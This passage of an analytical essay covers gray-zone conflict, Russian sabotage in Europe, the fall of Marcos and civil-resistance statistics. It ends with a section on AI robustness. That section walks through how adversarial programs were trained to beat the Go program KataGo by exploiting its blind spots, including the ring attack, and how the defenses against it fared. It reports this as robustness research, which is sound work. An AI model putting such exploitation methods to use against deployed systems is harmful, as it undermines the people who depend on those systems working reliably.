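Small steps make the problem worse. In an invented example, a disputed area is worth 100 to the defender, and the attacker takes it in ten steps worth 10 each. The defender loses 30 by fighting but keeps everything the attacker hasn't yet taken, including the part now in dispute. If the attacker tried to take the whole area at once, the defender would fight. When the attacker takes only a tenth, the defender can give way, lose 10, and fight later if the attacker comes back. If the attacker comes back with probability *q*, the defender's average loss from waiting is 10 + 30*q*, which is less than 30 if *q* is below two thirds. So a sensible defender gives way whenever it thinks another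 step is less likely than that. An attacker who pauses after every step and claims to be satisfied can keep the defender's estimate low and eventually take the whole area.

Mazarr suspects that an attacker cannot make real progress and also stay quiet enough to avoid a serious response. In 2015 he judged that sanctions and other reactions to their campaigns had almost certainly left Russia and Iran worse off.

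Strong countries use these methods too. Several of Qiao and Wang's examples of successful combination are American, including the mixture of bombing, diplomacy, sanctions and media pressure against Iraq. Mazarr describes the gray zone as attractive to states weaker than the United States, but China is far stronger than the Philippines, one of its targets. Like the September 11 attacks, the three doctrines support the weak claim but not the strong one, because in none of them is the method limited to the weaker or less intelligent side.

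### Crimea in 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine is the usual example of deniable attack, though it was much faster than the campaigns Mazarr had in mind. Ukraine's president fled Kyiv on 22 February 2014 after mass protests. On 27 February armed men in uniforms without insignia took over the Crimean parliament, whose members then appointed a new regional leader and called a referendum. Other unmarked troops surrounded Ukrainian bases. On 4 March President Vladimir Putin told reporters that the men were local self-defense groups. Crimea held the referendum under occupation on 16 March, and Putin signed a treaty annexing it on 18 March, 19 days after the seizure of the parliament. He did not admit until 17 April that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defense groups.

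The disguise may have made Ukrainian officers hesitate to fire on men who could have been local civilians. It didn't fool foreign governments for long, since US Secretary of State John Kerry publicly accused Russia of an invasion on 2 March. It also wasn't what kept Russia below the threshold of Article 5, which didn't apply because Ukraine wasn't a NATO member. Russia also benefited from having thousands of troops already at its leased naval base in Crimea and from facing a government in Kyiv that was only days old.

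In Crimea, speed probably mattered more than deniability. Once Russian troops controlled the peninsula, Ukraine could recover it only by starting a battle with a stronger, nuclear-armed neighbor. Mazarr says gray-zone strategies are meant to make the defender choose whether to escalate, and Crimea fits that part of his account well.

### Counting sabotage in Europe

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have blamed Russia for fires, bombs, jammed navigation signals and cut cables across the continent. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts destructive Russian attacks and plots from January 2022 to March 2025 and records the date, place, target and weapon for each. The number quadrupled from 2022 to 2023 and nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024. The attackers used explosives or incendiaries in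 35 percent of the attacks and blunt or edged instruments, including ships' anchors, in 27 percent. Many of the targets had links to aid for Ukraine. CSIS thinks Russian military intelligence was likely responsible for many of the attacks, through its own officers or local recruits.

Edwards and Seidenstein (2025) made a separate count for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure*. The number of operations almost quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026). Both counts show a steep rise in attacks but differ on its size, which is unsurprising because each has its own rules about what to include. The IISS dataset contains suspected as well as confirmed cases, according to StratNews Global's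 *Russia's expanding sabotage threatens Europe*.

Any count of sabotage attacks will be inexact because the attackers try to hide who they are. Counting only confirmed cases leaves out the attacks that were successfully disguised, but including suspected cases adds accidents and crimes committed by others. Some of the rise may also be due to police having started to look for Russian sabotage.

Some famous cases have proved doubtful. Many people suspected Russia when explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, but ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025) cites reporting by Der Spiegel that a secret Ukrainian team did it. It also cites a January 2025 Washington Post report in which officials blamed accidents for damage to undersea cables. If the officials are right, the sabotage counts may include accidents.

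The tanker *Eagle S* shows how long the doubt can last. Investigators suspected it of cutting a cable in the Gulf of Finland with its anchor on Christmas Day 2024, and CSIS reports that several European agencies thought the damage was sabotage. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case against the captain and two officers, finding that it had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters. Finland had the ship, the crew and the broken cable, but the court did not rule on whether a crime had taken place.

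Attacks slowed in the first half of 2025. Alfapress, an Albanian news site, reports that the IISS study gives no clear reason. S&P Global's *What is the outlook for Russia-directed sabotage in Europe?* (2025) interprets the decline as a change of approach and predicts more attacks in 2026. The CSIS and IISS counts both end by mid-2025, so they can't be used to test that prediction. The decline could also mean that arrests and expulsions of Russian intelligence officers had made attacks harder to carry out.

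Edwards and Seidenstein conclude that Russia has so far failed in its main aim, which includes weakening European support for Ukraine, although European governments have struggled to agree on a response. Deniability also has drawbacks for the attacker. Criminals working for cash are harder to trace to Moscow, but Moscow also has less control over them. CSIS quotes Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, as saying that Russia's use of proxies makes its operations less professional.

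### Loose words and old practices

Critics say the concepts are too loose to explain much. *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) quotes the analyst Adam Elkus, who wrote that the idea "lacks even the most basic strategic sense". In *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*, Mazarr (2015) replied that Elkus was right to call the concept muddled and not new, "but only to a degree". He argued that states do look for subtle ways to get what they want when open war is too risky.

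Loose use has blurred "hybrid" more than the other terms. CSIS says European governments often use it for action below the level of conventional war, whereas Hoffman defined it for opponents who fight with missiles and guerrillas at once. Qiao and Wang stretch "war" to cover foreign aid and cultural influence. If all of that is war, a government can no longer tell from the word "attack" whether to send soldiers, police or a trade negotiator.

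The practices are old. Mazarr mentions Greek city-states that stirred up slave revolts in rival cities. Riehle (2025), in *Lessons from History about Russian Sabotage*, describes how the KGB, the Soviet security service, planned operations against critical infrastructure during the Cold War. Mazarr argues that the method deserves attention now partly because of newer tools, such as cyberattacks, and partly because the major powers use it much more.

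The "Gerasimov doctrine" shows how naming a practice can mislead people. In 2013 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, published an article about new forms of conflict. The Internet Governance Project says he was describing what he took to be American activity in Libya and the Arab Spring. The Russia expert Mark Galeotti used the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" on his blog, and after Crimea many people in the West took it for a Russian plan. Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine* says Galeotti never meant it literally. He withdrew the phrase in a 2018 Foreign Policy article, "I'm Sorry for Creating the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'".

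The mistake matters because a defender who believes in a master plan will look for its next step. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no ‘new way of war’* (2018), a blog post that cites Galeotti's journal article on the subject, calls Russia "an adhocracy", run by feuding people and interests. If that is right, many of Russia's moves are improvised, and a defender can't predict them by studying the supposed doctrine.

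### Is a threshold a rule?

A state that carefully stays below a threshold is obeying a kind of rule. CSIS quotes a Norwegian intelligence assessment that Russia wants to avoid anything that could trigger Article 5. In Huizinga's terms, such a state is a cheat rather than a spoilsport. Mazarr says the states he studied want to change the international order without losing their place in it. A defender can therefore threaten to take away something they value, such as trade.

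But nobody has written down exactly where the line is, so an attacker has to find it by trial. PISM, a Polish research institute, says one purpose of Russia's actions against Baltic Sea states was to test their reactions. The defender can also move the line after the attack, which a chess arbiter can't do. The diplomats who drafted Article 5 were thinking of a Soviet invasion, but the day after the September 11 attacks, NATO's members agreed that the article would cover those attacks if they had been directed from abroad.

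Lowering the threshold in advance has had less visible effect. In 2016 NATO declared that it could invoke Article 5 in response to hybrid warfare. Sabotage still rose steeply from 2022 to 2024, and NATO didn't invoke the article over it. The war in Ukraine gave Russia much stronger reasons to strike, so the declaration may have prevented worse attacks.

Ukraine went further and used force. In April 2014 armed men began taking over towns in the east, much as others had in Crimea. This time Kyiv sent the army, under the legal label of an "anti-terrorist operation". Its troops recovered several towns by the summer, but regular Russian forces intervened in August, and the fighting continued for years. Mazarr warned in 2015 that a state whose gray-zone campaign fails may escalate if it considers the goal vital. Lindsay explains the full-scale invasion of 2022 in a similar way.

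A lower threshold for war also commits the defender, because a government that promises to treat a cut cable as an act of war must either fight over a cable or show that it didn't mean what it said. CSIS recommends a more flexible response, with heavier sanctions, cyber operations against Russian military and commercial targets, and action against the tankers Russia uses to evade sanctions. These measures would penalize sabotage without promising war, though several are themselves gray-zone methods.

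## When does mass non-cooperation defeat an armed opponent?

A government that secretly cuts its neighbor's cables still has something to lose, such as trade. People who strike against a dictator behave more like Huizinga's spoilsport, because they stop doing the things the dictator needs to stay in power. *Civil resistance* is organized unarmed struggle through protests, strikes, boycotts and the withdrawal of cooperation. It is a national-scale form of refusal, one of the four exits.

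Mass non-cooperation can defeat an opponent who has an army. In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had tanks, artillery and fighter planes, but he lost power in four days, largely because people stopped carrying out his orders.

### What a ruler needs from other people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp started from the observation that a ruler is personally no more powerful than anyone else. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, names six sources of a ruler's power: authority (people's belief in the ruler's right to rule), the number of people who obey and help, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources such as money and transport, and the ability to punish. His argument then goes like this:

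1. Each source comes through other people. Clerks collect the taxes, engineers keep the lights on, suppliers deliver the fuel and soldiers guard the palace.
2. If enough of them stop, the ruler can't carry out his decisions, even if nobody attacks him.
3. He can punish those who refuse, but he needs police and soldiers to do it, and they can refuse too.
4. Punishment restores his power only if it frightens people into cooperating again. An engineer in prison doesn't run a power station.
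5. Brutality against unarmed people can unite the opposition and win it support, so that still more people withdraw. Sharp called this "political jiu-jitsu", according to the Center for the Working Poor's *Power and Struggle*.

*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review by Brian Martin, calls Sharp's theory a "consent theory of power", in which consent includes passive acquiescence. A clerk who hates the government but processes its payroll still helps keep it in office.

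Sharp thought a few brave individuals were usually not enough, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one at a time. Refusal has to come from groups that can act independently, such as churches, unions, professions and towns. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, a chapter hosted by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, he says rulers often try to break up or take over such groups for this reason. Where they have succeeded, people may share the same anger and still be unable to act together.

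Unlike the surprise attacks on airliners and air bases, mass non-cooperation can work even when the ruler expects it. Sharp's list of nearly two hundred methods, including vigils, strikes and parallel governments, is available to any secret police force. A government facing a general strike knows what is happening but may have no one to replace the strikers.

### Who deserted Marcos, and when

Marcos had ruled by martial law from 1972 with American support. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) dates the mass uprising against him from August 1983, when a military escort killed the opposition leader Benigno Aquino Jr. at Manila's airport. The Catholic hierarchy, which had partly cooperated with Marcos, began denouncing his government's abuses, and business owners organized weekly demonstrations. Marcos then called an early presidential election for 7 February 1986, expecting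 to win or rig it. His opponent was Aquino's widow, Corazon.

Groups stopped cooperating in roughly this order:

| Date | Who | What they refused to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–85 | Church leaders and business owners | Stay quiet about the government's abuses |
| 9 February 1986 | 35 workers at the official vote count | Go on tallying results they believed were false |
| Mid-February | Customers of companies and banks run by Marcos's friends | Buy their goods or leave money with them |
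| 22 February | The defense minister, the deputy head of the armed forces and fewer than 500 men | Recognize Marcos as president |
| 23 February | Police in Manila | Disperse the crowds |
| 24 February | A helicopter wing, naval officers, fighter pilots and a marine colonel | Attack the rebels |
| 24 February | The American government | Go on backing Marcos |

The vote counters were among the first government workers to walk out. NZPA-Reuter's *Counters claim proof of fraud* reports that their computer printouts showed Corazon Aquino slightly ahead while the public tally board showed Marcos leading. Bantayog ng mga Bayani's *Comelec Walkout of 1986* counts 30 women and five men in the walkout. Marcos could replace these 35 computer workers more easily than he could replace their testimony that the count was honest.

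The military revolt began as a failed coup. According to the Inquirer's *Timeline* (2014), officers planned to storm the palace early on 23 February, but a palace guard they had recruited as a spy confessed to his commander. The defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, withdrew with the plotters to a military camp on the EDSA highway, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. They had no aircraft, armor or artillery. Enrile told Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, that he expected to be dead within an hour. That night Sin went on Catholic radio and asked people to support the rebels. Crowds surrounded the camps and brought food. General Fabian Ver, the head of the armed forces, ordered the camps' water and electricity cut off, but nobody carried out the order.

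The Inquirer's *EDSA DAY 2* (2014) recounts that the next afternoon people blocked the road in front of seven tanks and two battalions of marines, and the tanks eventually turned back. On the morning of 24 February, a marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had his guns trained on the rebel camp when he received an order to attack. He replied that his men were looking for maps. When the order came again twenty minutes later, he said he was still positioning his cannons. He withdrew soon after noon. The Inquirer also describes two fighter planes whose pilots had orders to bomb the camp but flew to an American air base instead.

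The US government had told Marcos before dawn that his time in power was over. At 5 a.m. on 25 February he phoned Senator Paul Laxalt to ask whether he should resign, and Laxalt advised him to "cut, and cut cleanly". According to the Inquirer, American helicopters picked up Marcos and his family that evening.

This fits Sharp's theory well, but the revolt wasn't entirely unarmed. Rebel helicopters destroyed other helicopters at an air base, and soldiers fought over a television station. The crowds had gathered to protect armed rebels who had been planning to take power themselves. The rebels would probably not have survived the first night without this protection, but their presence gave soldiers who wanted to desert an obvious place to go.

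Economic pressure had little time to work. Corazon Aquino's program of boycotts was a week old when the revolt began. Stephan and Chenoweth date a general strike to the day after Marcos's inauguration, but he was inaugurated at about noon on 25 February and left the palace that night, so a strike the next day can't have helped to remove him. He fell because the people who were supposed to use force for him stopped doing so, and because the United States withdrew the aid that kept his government going.

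Communist guerrillas had fought Marcos for years without causing similar disobedience among his soldiers. A soldier could refuse orders to fire on nuns without fearing that they would kill him, but he could not be sure that guerrillas would spare him.

### Counting 323 campaigns

One case can't show whether unarmed movements usually do better than armed ones. When the political scientist Erica Chenoweth began studying the question in 2006, the expected answer was no, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a list of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006.

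They defined a campaign as a series of observable, continuous actions in pursuit of a political objective. Unlike a riot, a campaign usually had leaders and often a name. Nearly all the campaigns on the list aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. The list therefore leaves out movements such as the American civil rights movement, which wanted changes that a government could make while staying in power.

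Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won large concessions but fell short of their aim counted as limited successes. All others counted as failures, including those still going on in 2006.

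Nonviolent campaigns also did better than violent ones when governments used force against them. Stephan and Chenoweth describe them as more than six times likelier to succeed in that situation, but this figure compares ratios of successes to failures, not success rates. If violent campaigns had one success for every three failures, nonviolent campaigns would have 6.39 successes for every three failures. Leaving partial successes aside, the nonviolent success rate would be 68 percent, less than three times the violent rate of 25 percent.

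Two other results support Sharp's theory less than people often assume. Nonviolent campaigns that met with government violence did no better than those that didn't. Repression can backfire, as the killing of Aquino did, but a movement has no reason to expect it to. Nonviolent campaigns were also not significantly more likely than violent ones to cause large-scale defections by soldiers and police, although Stephan and Chenoweth had predicted they would be.

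The ratio of successes to failures was about 46 times as high for nonviolent campaigns with major defections as for those without. Some of this difference must arise because soldiers are more willing to desert a government that is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign and acknowledge that their data can't establish whether the defections came before the government began to fall.

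### Missing failures and burning cars

The list of nonviolent campaigns came from books and specialists on nonviolent action, while the violent ones came mainly from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Both methods miss movements that a government crushed at the start. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study, especially for nonviolent campaigns, because a march that police break up in an afternoon may never appear in the literature.

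Many failed nonviolent campaigns would have to be missing from the list to close the gap. For every 100 nonviolent campaigns listed, 53 succeeded, so it would take about 104 unrecorded failures to lower the success rate to 26 percent (53/204), the rate for violent campaigns. There could be that many, but the list also omits armed groups that the police arrested before their first attack, and adding them would lower the rate for violent campaigns.

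Deciding which campaigns were nonviolent is harder. Stephan and Chenoweth classed campaigns as nonviolent if they were "primarily or entirely nonviolent" and as violent if they involved a significant amount of violence. Many movements have a violent flank, a group that fights alongside the unarmed majority, so somebody has to decide how much violence is significant. Alexei Anisin, whose criticisms appear in the *3.5% rule* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, says the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. He also says it ignores unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, which helped some revolutions succeed.

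To see how much reclassification could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that 53 of 100 nonviolent campaigns succeed and 52 of 200 violent ones do. A critic reclassifies 20 of the nonviolent campaigns as violent, including 15 of the successes. The nonviolent success rate falls from 53 to 47.5 percent (38 out of 80), and the violent rate rises from 26 to about 30 percent (67 out of 220). The gap shrinks from 27 points to 17. Moving enough successful campaigns could close it, so the result depends on judgments about cases like the Philippines, where unarmed crowds protected armed men.

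Movements, like the guerrillas in Arreguín-Toft's data, also choose methods that suit their circumstances. One that already has the support of churches, unions and sympathetic officers has good reason to call a strike, so such allies may account for some of the difference in success rates. The comparison is still useful evidence that unarmed movements can beat armed governments, and often do, but it is weaker evidence that a particular guerrilla army would do better if it disarmed.

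### The 3.5 percent rule

The best-known number from this research is a threshold of 3.5 percent of the population. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, told BBC readers that protests involving that share had never failed to bring about change. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes how the figure spread through newsletters, videos and activists' websites, and quotes an organizer who called it "kind of a golden rule".

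The 3.5 percent rule concerns the number of people at a movement's largest event. The Philippines had roughly 55 million people in 1986, so the threshold would have been about 1.9 million. Stephan and Chenoweth put attendance at Corazon Aquino's victory rally at two million, just above that threshold. But on the day the tanks stopped, the crowd on EDSA was only 300,000 to 400,000, well under 1 percent of the population, according to reports that Marcos dismissed. That crowd stood in the tanks' way, and the soldiers facing it were already unsure whom to obey.

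Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5 percent figure a descriptive statistic from a sample of past movements, and "a tendency, rather than a law". Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. At least one movement that did reach it, in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, failed decisively, although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth also warns against aiming for the number without building wider support. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, Chenoweth compares a large turnout to the tip of an iceberg, since many more people usually support a movement than join it in the streets. Organizers who drew 3.5 percent of the population to a square with a free concert would reach the number without having that wider support.

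### Fewer successes since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since about 2010 than in the decades before. One explanation is that they have become smaller. A railway can keep running with some delays when a tenth of its workers strike, but not when nine tenths do.

A second explanation is that movements are less well organized. Phones and social media can fill a square in a day, but they don't by themselves create a strike fund, agreed leaders or a plan for the second month. In the Philippines, half a million volunteers had trained to monitor the election, and the church had its own newspaper and radio station. Those institutions took years to build, and they already existed when Enrile needed a crowd at a few hours' notice.

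Rulers have probably learned as well. Stephan and Chenoweth noted in 2008 that governments had developed ways to prevent outrage over repression. A government that arrests organizers one by one gives television crews much less to film than one that shoots into a funeral procession. Governments can also keep officers' families comfortable and divide the police into separate units, so that a mutiny in one doesn't spread.

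Some of the decline may come from how campaigns are counted. Stephan and Chenoweth's original rule treated unfinished campaigns as failures, and recent campaigns are the most likely to be unfinished. Small, unsuccessful protests also leave better records now than they did in 1930, so the list includes a larger share of recent failures. Both explanations are plausible, and so is a real decline.

Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since revised the dataset several times to widen it and correct errors. The 53 percent figure covers campaigns up to 2006, and many of the latest ones had just succeeded, in countries such as Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Nepal. It would be a poor forecast for a movement starting in 2026.

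### Refusal by people the ruler can do without

Turnout and organization matter because of what they take away from the ruler. Sharp says that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse to obey and "the degree of the rulers' dependence upon them". Dependence is the easiest factor to overlook because it is less visible than a crowd.

Suppose one government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on its citizens' work and 20 percent from an oil field run by foreign staff, and a neighboring government has the reverse proportions. If half the citizens in each country stop working and the oil keeps flowing, the first government loses 40 percent of its revenue and the second loses 10 percent. The same level of participation does more damage to the first government because it depends more on its citizens' work. A ruler who could use AI systems in place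 of clerks and soldiers would depend on even fewer people.

Bahrain resembles the second country. Most of its citizens are Shia Muslims, but the royal family is Sunni, and its police and army took few Shia recruits and hired many Sunnis from abroad. Oil paid for most of the government's budget, and foreigners held most of the country's jobs. When mass protests began in February 2011, protesters filled the center of the capital, but few of the police and soldiers facing them were their relatives or neighbors. In March, Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government, which cleared the protesters' camp two days later. Unions called a general strike, and employers dismissed thousands of workers.

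The strike was a nuisance to Bahrain's rulers, so they did need some of the strikers. The foreign troops may have been enough to save the rulers whatever the strikers did. But foreign support is part of the explanation, since a ruler who can get soldiers and money from a neighbor needs less from his own subjects. Marcos also depended on foreign support, and he lost it.

A movement whose cooperation its opponent doesn't need may still reach people whose cooperation the opponent does need. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and close to a third of the original population died. The government paid more than 100,000 Indonesians to settle there. An occupier that does this wants the land much more than the inhabitants' cooperation, and a strike by East Timorese farmers would hardly have troubled it. By 1980 the Indonesian army had also destroyed most of the armed resistance.

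From 1988 the East Timorese turned mainly to unarmed protest. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession, and a British filmmaker recorded it. The resistance then set out to win over Indonesians and foreign governments. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how East Timorese students learned Indonesian, demonstrated alongside Indonesian opponents of the dictator Suharto, and climbed the fences of Western embassies in Jakarta to hold sit-ins. In 1992 the US Congress cut off money for training Indonesian officers. Within Indonesia, business leaders lost interest in paying for the occupation, and younger officers began to call for reform.

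Suharto resigned in May 1998. The next year his successor allowed a referendum, in which almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. Militias backed by Indonesia then destroyed much of the territory, and an international force led by Australia had to intervene. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 had helped the East Timorese by turning many Indonesians against Suharto and making the occupation harder to afford. Without the crisis, the Indonesians they had spent years persuading might have stayed loyal to him for much longer.

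## Can AI systems cope when the rules are unknown or change?

When the East Timorese turned from guerrilla war to sit-ins at foreign embassies, Indonesia's officers could see that the contest had changed, even if they had no good reply. A program trained for one contest might keep playing it after the contest has changed. To test for this weakness, researchers have played strange but legal moves against strong programs, changed games after training, and given programs games without explaining the rules. Programs trained on a single game often failed when they faced strange moves or altered games. General-purpose models, however, have recently become very good at working out unstated rules.

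### Strange moves in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group of stones that the opponent completely surrounds comes off the board. KataGo, which learned by self-play, was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how they trained other programs solely to beat it:

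1. The attacking program plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When it plans ahead, it uses KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo or one that searches further ahead.

One attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker against it. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and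 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo, which beats professionals, only because they exploit its particular blind spots.

Since the attackers made only legal moves, they used none of the four exits. Like the German advance through the Ardennes, the ring attack was something the loser could have considered. A program with a superhuman record can therefore have a serious hidden weakness even under closed rules, which strengthens the weak claim. The attack gives less support to the strong claim, because a program found it by practising on a copy of its victim, and few real opponents have a copy of the system they face. Once human experts had seen the attack, though, they could use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

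Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had already begun to start a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. They also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. New attackers still beat all three with versions of the ring attack, even at a high search setting (65,536 positions a move):

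| Defense | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Different kind of neural network | 78% |

KataGo did learn to resist the particular attack it practised against. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that one retrained version, without searching ahead, beat the original ring attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games. Slight variations on the attack still beat the retrained versions, although a person who understands one ring attack can easily handle the others.

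The defenses also made attacks require more computation. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or updating the defender as new attacks appear, which is roughly what Libratus did overnight.

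### Games that change after training

DARPA's SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) studied how AI systems handle sudden changes. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that some teams invented the changes and others built agents to detect and adapt to them. The program sorted changes into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

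In one SAIL-ON test, described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), an agent played 100 games of Monopoly in a row against three simple programs, and the evaluators changed the game partway through. The agent won 76 percent of games without a change. After a change, it won between 29 and 94 percent, depending on the type. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent, so the worst change wiped out nearly all of the agent's advantage. The agent could also do well when it was poor at detecting a change. On one type, it scored only 32 percent for detection but won 82 percent of its games, presumably because its usual strategy still worked.

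SAIL-ON's researchers also planned for cases where an agent notices a change but can't adapt. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario in which an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 for recognizing that something has changed and calling the mission off. Designers can therefore give AI systems, too, the option of refusing to take part.

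People usually cope well with changes like these. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics tasks, human players scored above 80 percent on most of the 40 combinations of task and change.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) compared people with programs on altered Atari games. The programs had trained on 200 million frames of each original game. Most of the alterations made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving away from it. This shouldn't affect a player who watches the ball, but programs had learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it.

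Among the programs that learn directly from the screen, IMPALA coped best, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of 15 altered games. The others' performance fell further. About 130 people also took part. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played that game and its altered version for 15 minutes apiece. They did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games.

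The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 alterations partly because most of the programs did badly on them. The people were beginners who could still improve with practice, while the programs had stopped learning and their scores, which started very high, had further to fall. On a wider set of altered games, IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert humans. Even so, the drops in the programs' scores support the weak claim, especially since most of the changes made the games easier.

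People who suspect a change can investigate it. In *The Othello AI Arena* (2025), which alters the board and capture rules of Othello, human players said they used the first game to try different moves and learn how the new version worked. The Atari programs could not learn during the test, but a language model can experiment and keep notes.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure this kind of exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes interactive environments in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do, how the objects behave or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by acting. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later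 levels combine what the player has learned.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each environment and kept it only if at least two completed all its levels the first time they saw it. Humans have therefore solved every environment it kept, but a typical person may fail some of them.

The scoring rewards using few actions. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI system needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, a system that took 20 scores (10/20)² = 25 percent, and one that took 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. A low total can therefore come from solving few levels or from using many more actions than a human would.

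When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the paper's April revision. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's model reached 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

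Astra's two scores differ mainly because of memory. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other version keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain from the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with OpenAI's tools Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting turned off. Much of Astra's remaining difficulty on the standard test was apparently in keeping track of what it had learned rather than in learning it.

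The standard score is better for comparing companies' models because they are all tested with the same software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on it, so the fair comparison is with Astra's standard score of 62.7 percent, although many news reports used Astra's 99.9 percent. That higher score may be better for comparing Astra with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning.

With OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle fights and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Anyone defending the strong claim can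 no longer assume that people will work out an unfamiliar situation faster than AI systems.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what the games measure. *DiG-bench* (2026), a rival set of discovery games, attributes part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty to perception and describes the underlying ideas as fairly simple. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the obstacle, citing one game on which Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent when researchers gave it software with a suitable strategy. The paper also warns that a developer could raise a model's score by training it on many similar games, even if the test games stay private.

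### Hidden rules that change

ARC-AGI-3's rules are hidden, but they stay the same, and the guards in the maze don't invent new ways to stop the player. ARC Prize acknowledges that the environments have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". The commander of a real city gets no second attempt, but a player can usually recover from a mistake with a few extra actions, and some games have an undo button.

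Other recent tests also keep their rules constant. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has 20 games, some with rules that contradict what players know from ordinary games, but each game's main rule stays the same across attempts. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) adds other agents and keeps the same map and hidden rule for five trials.

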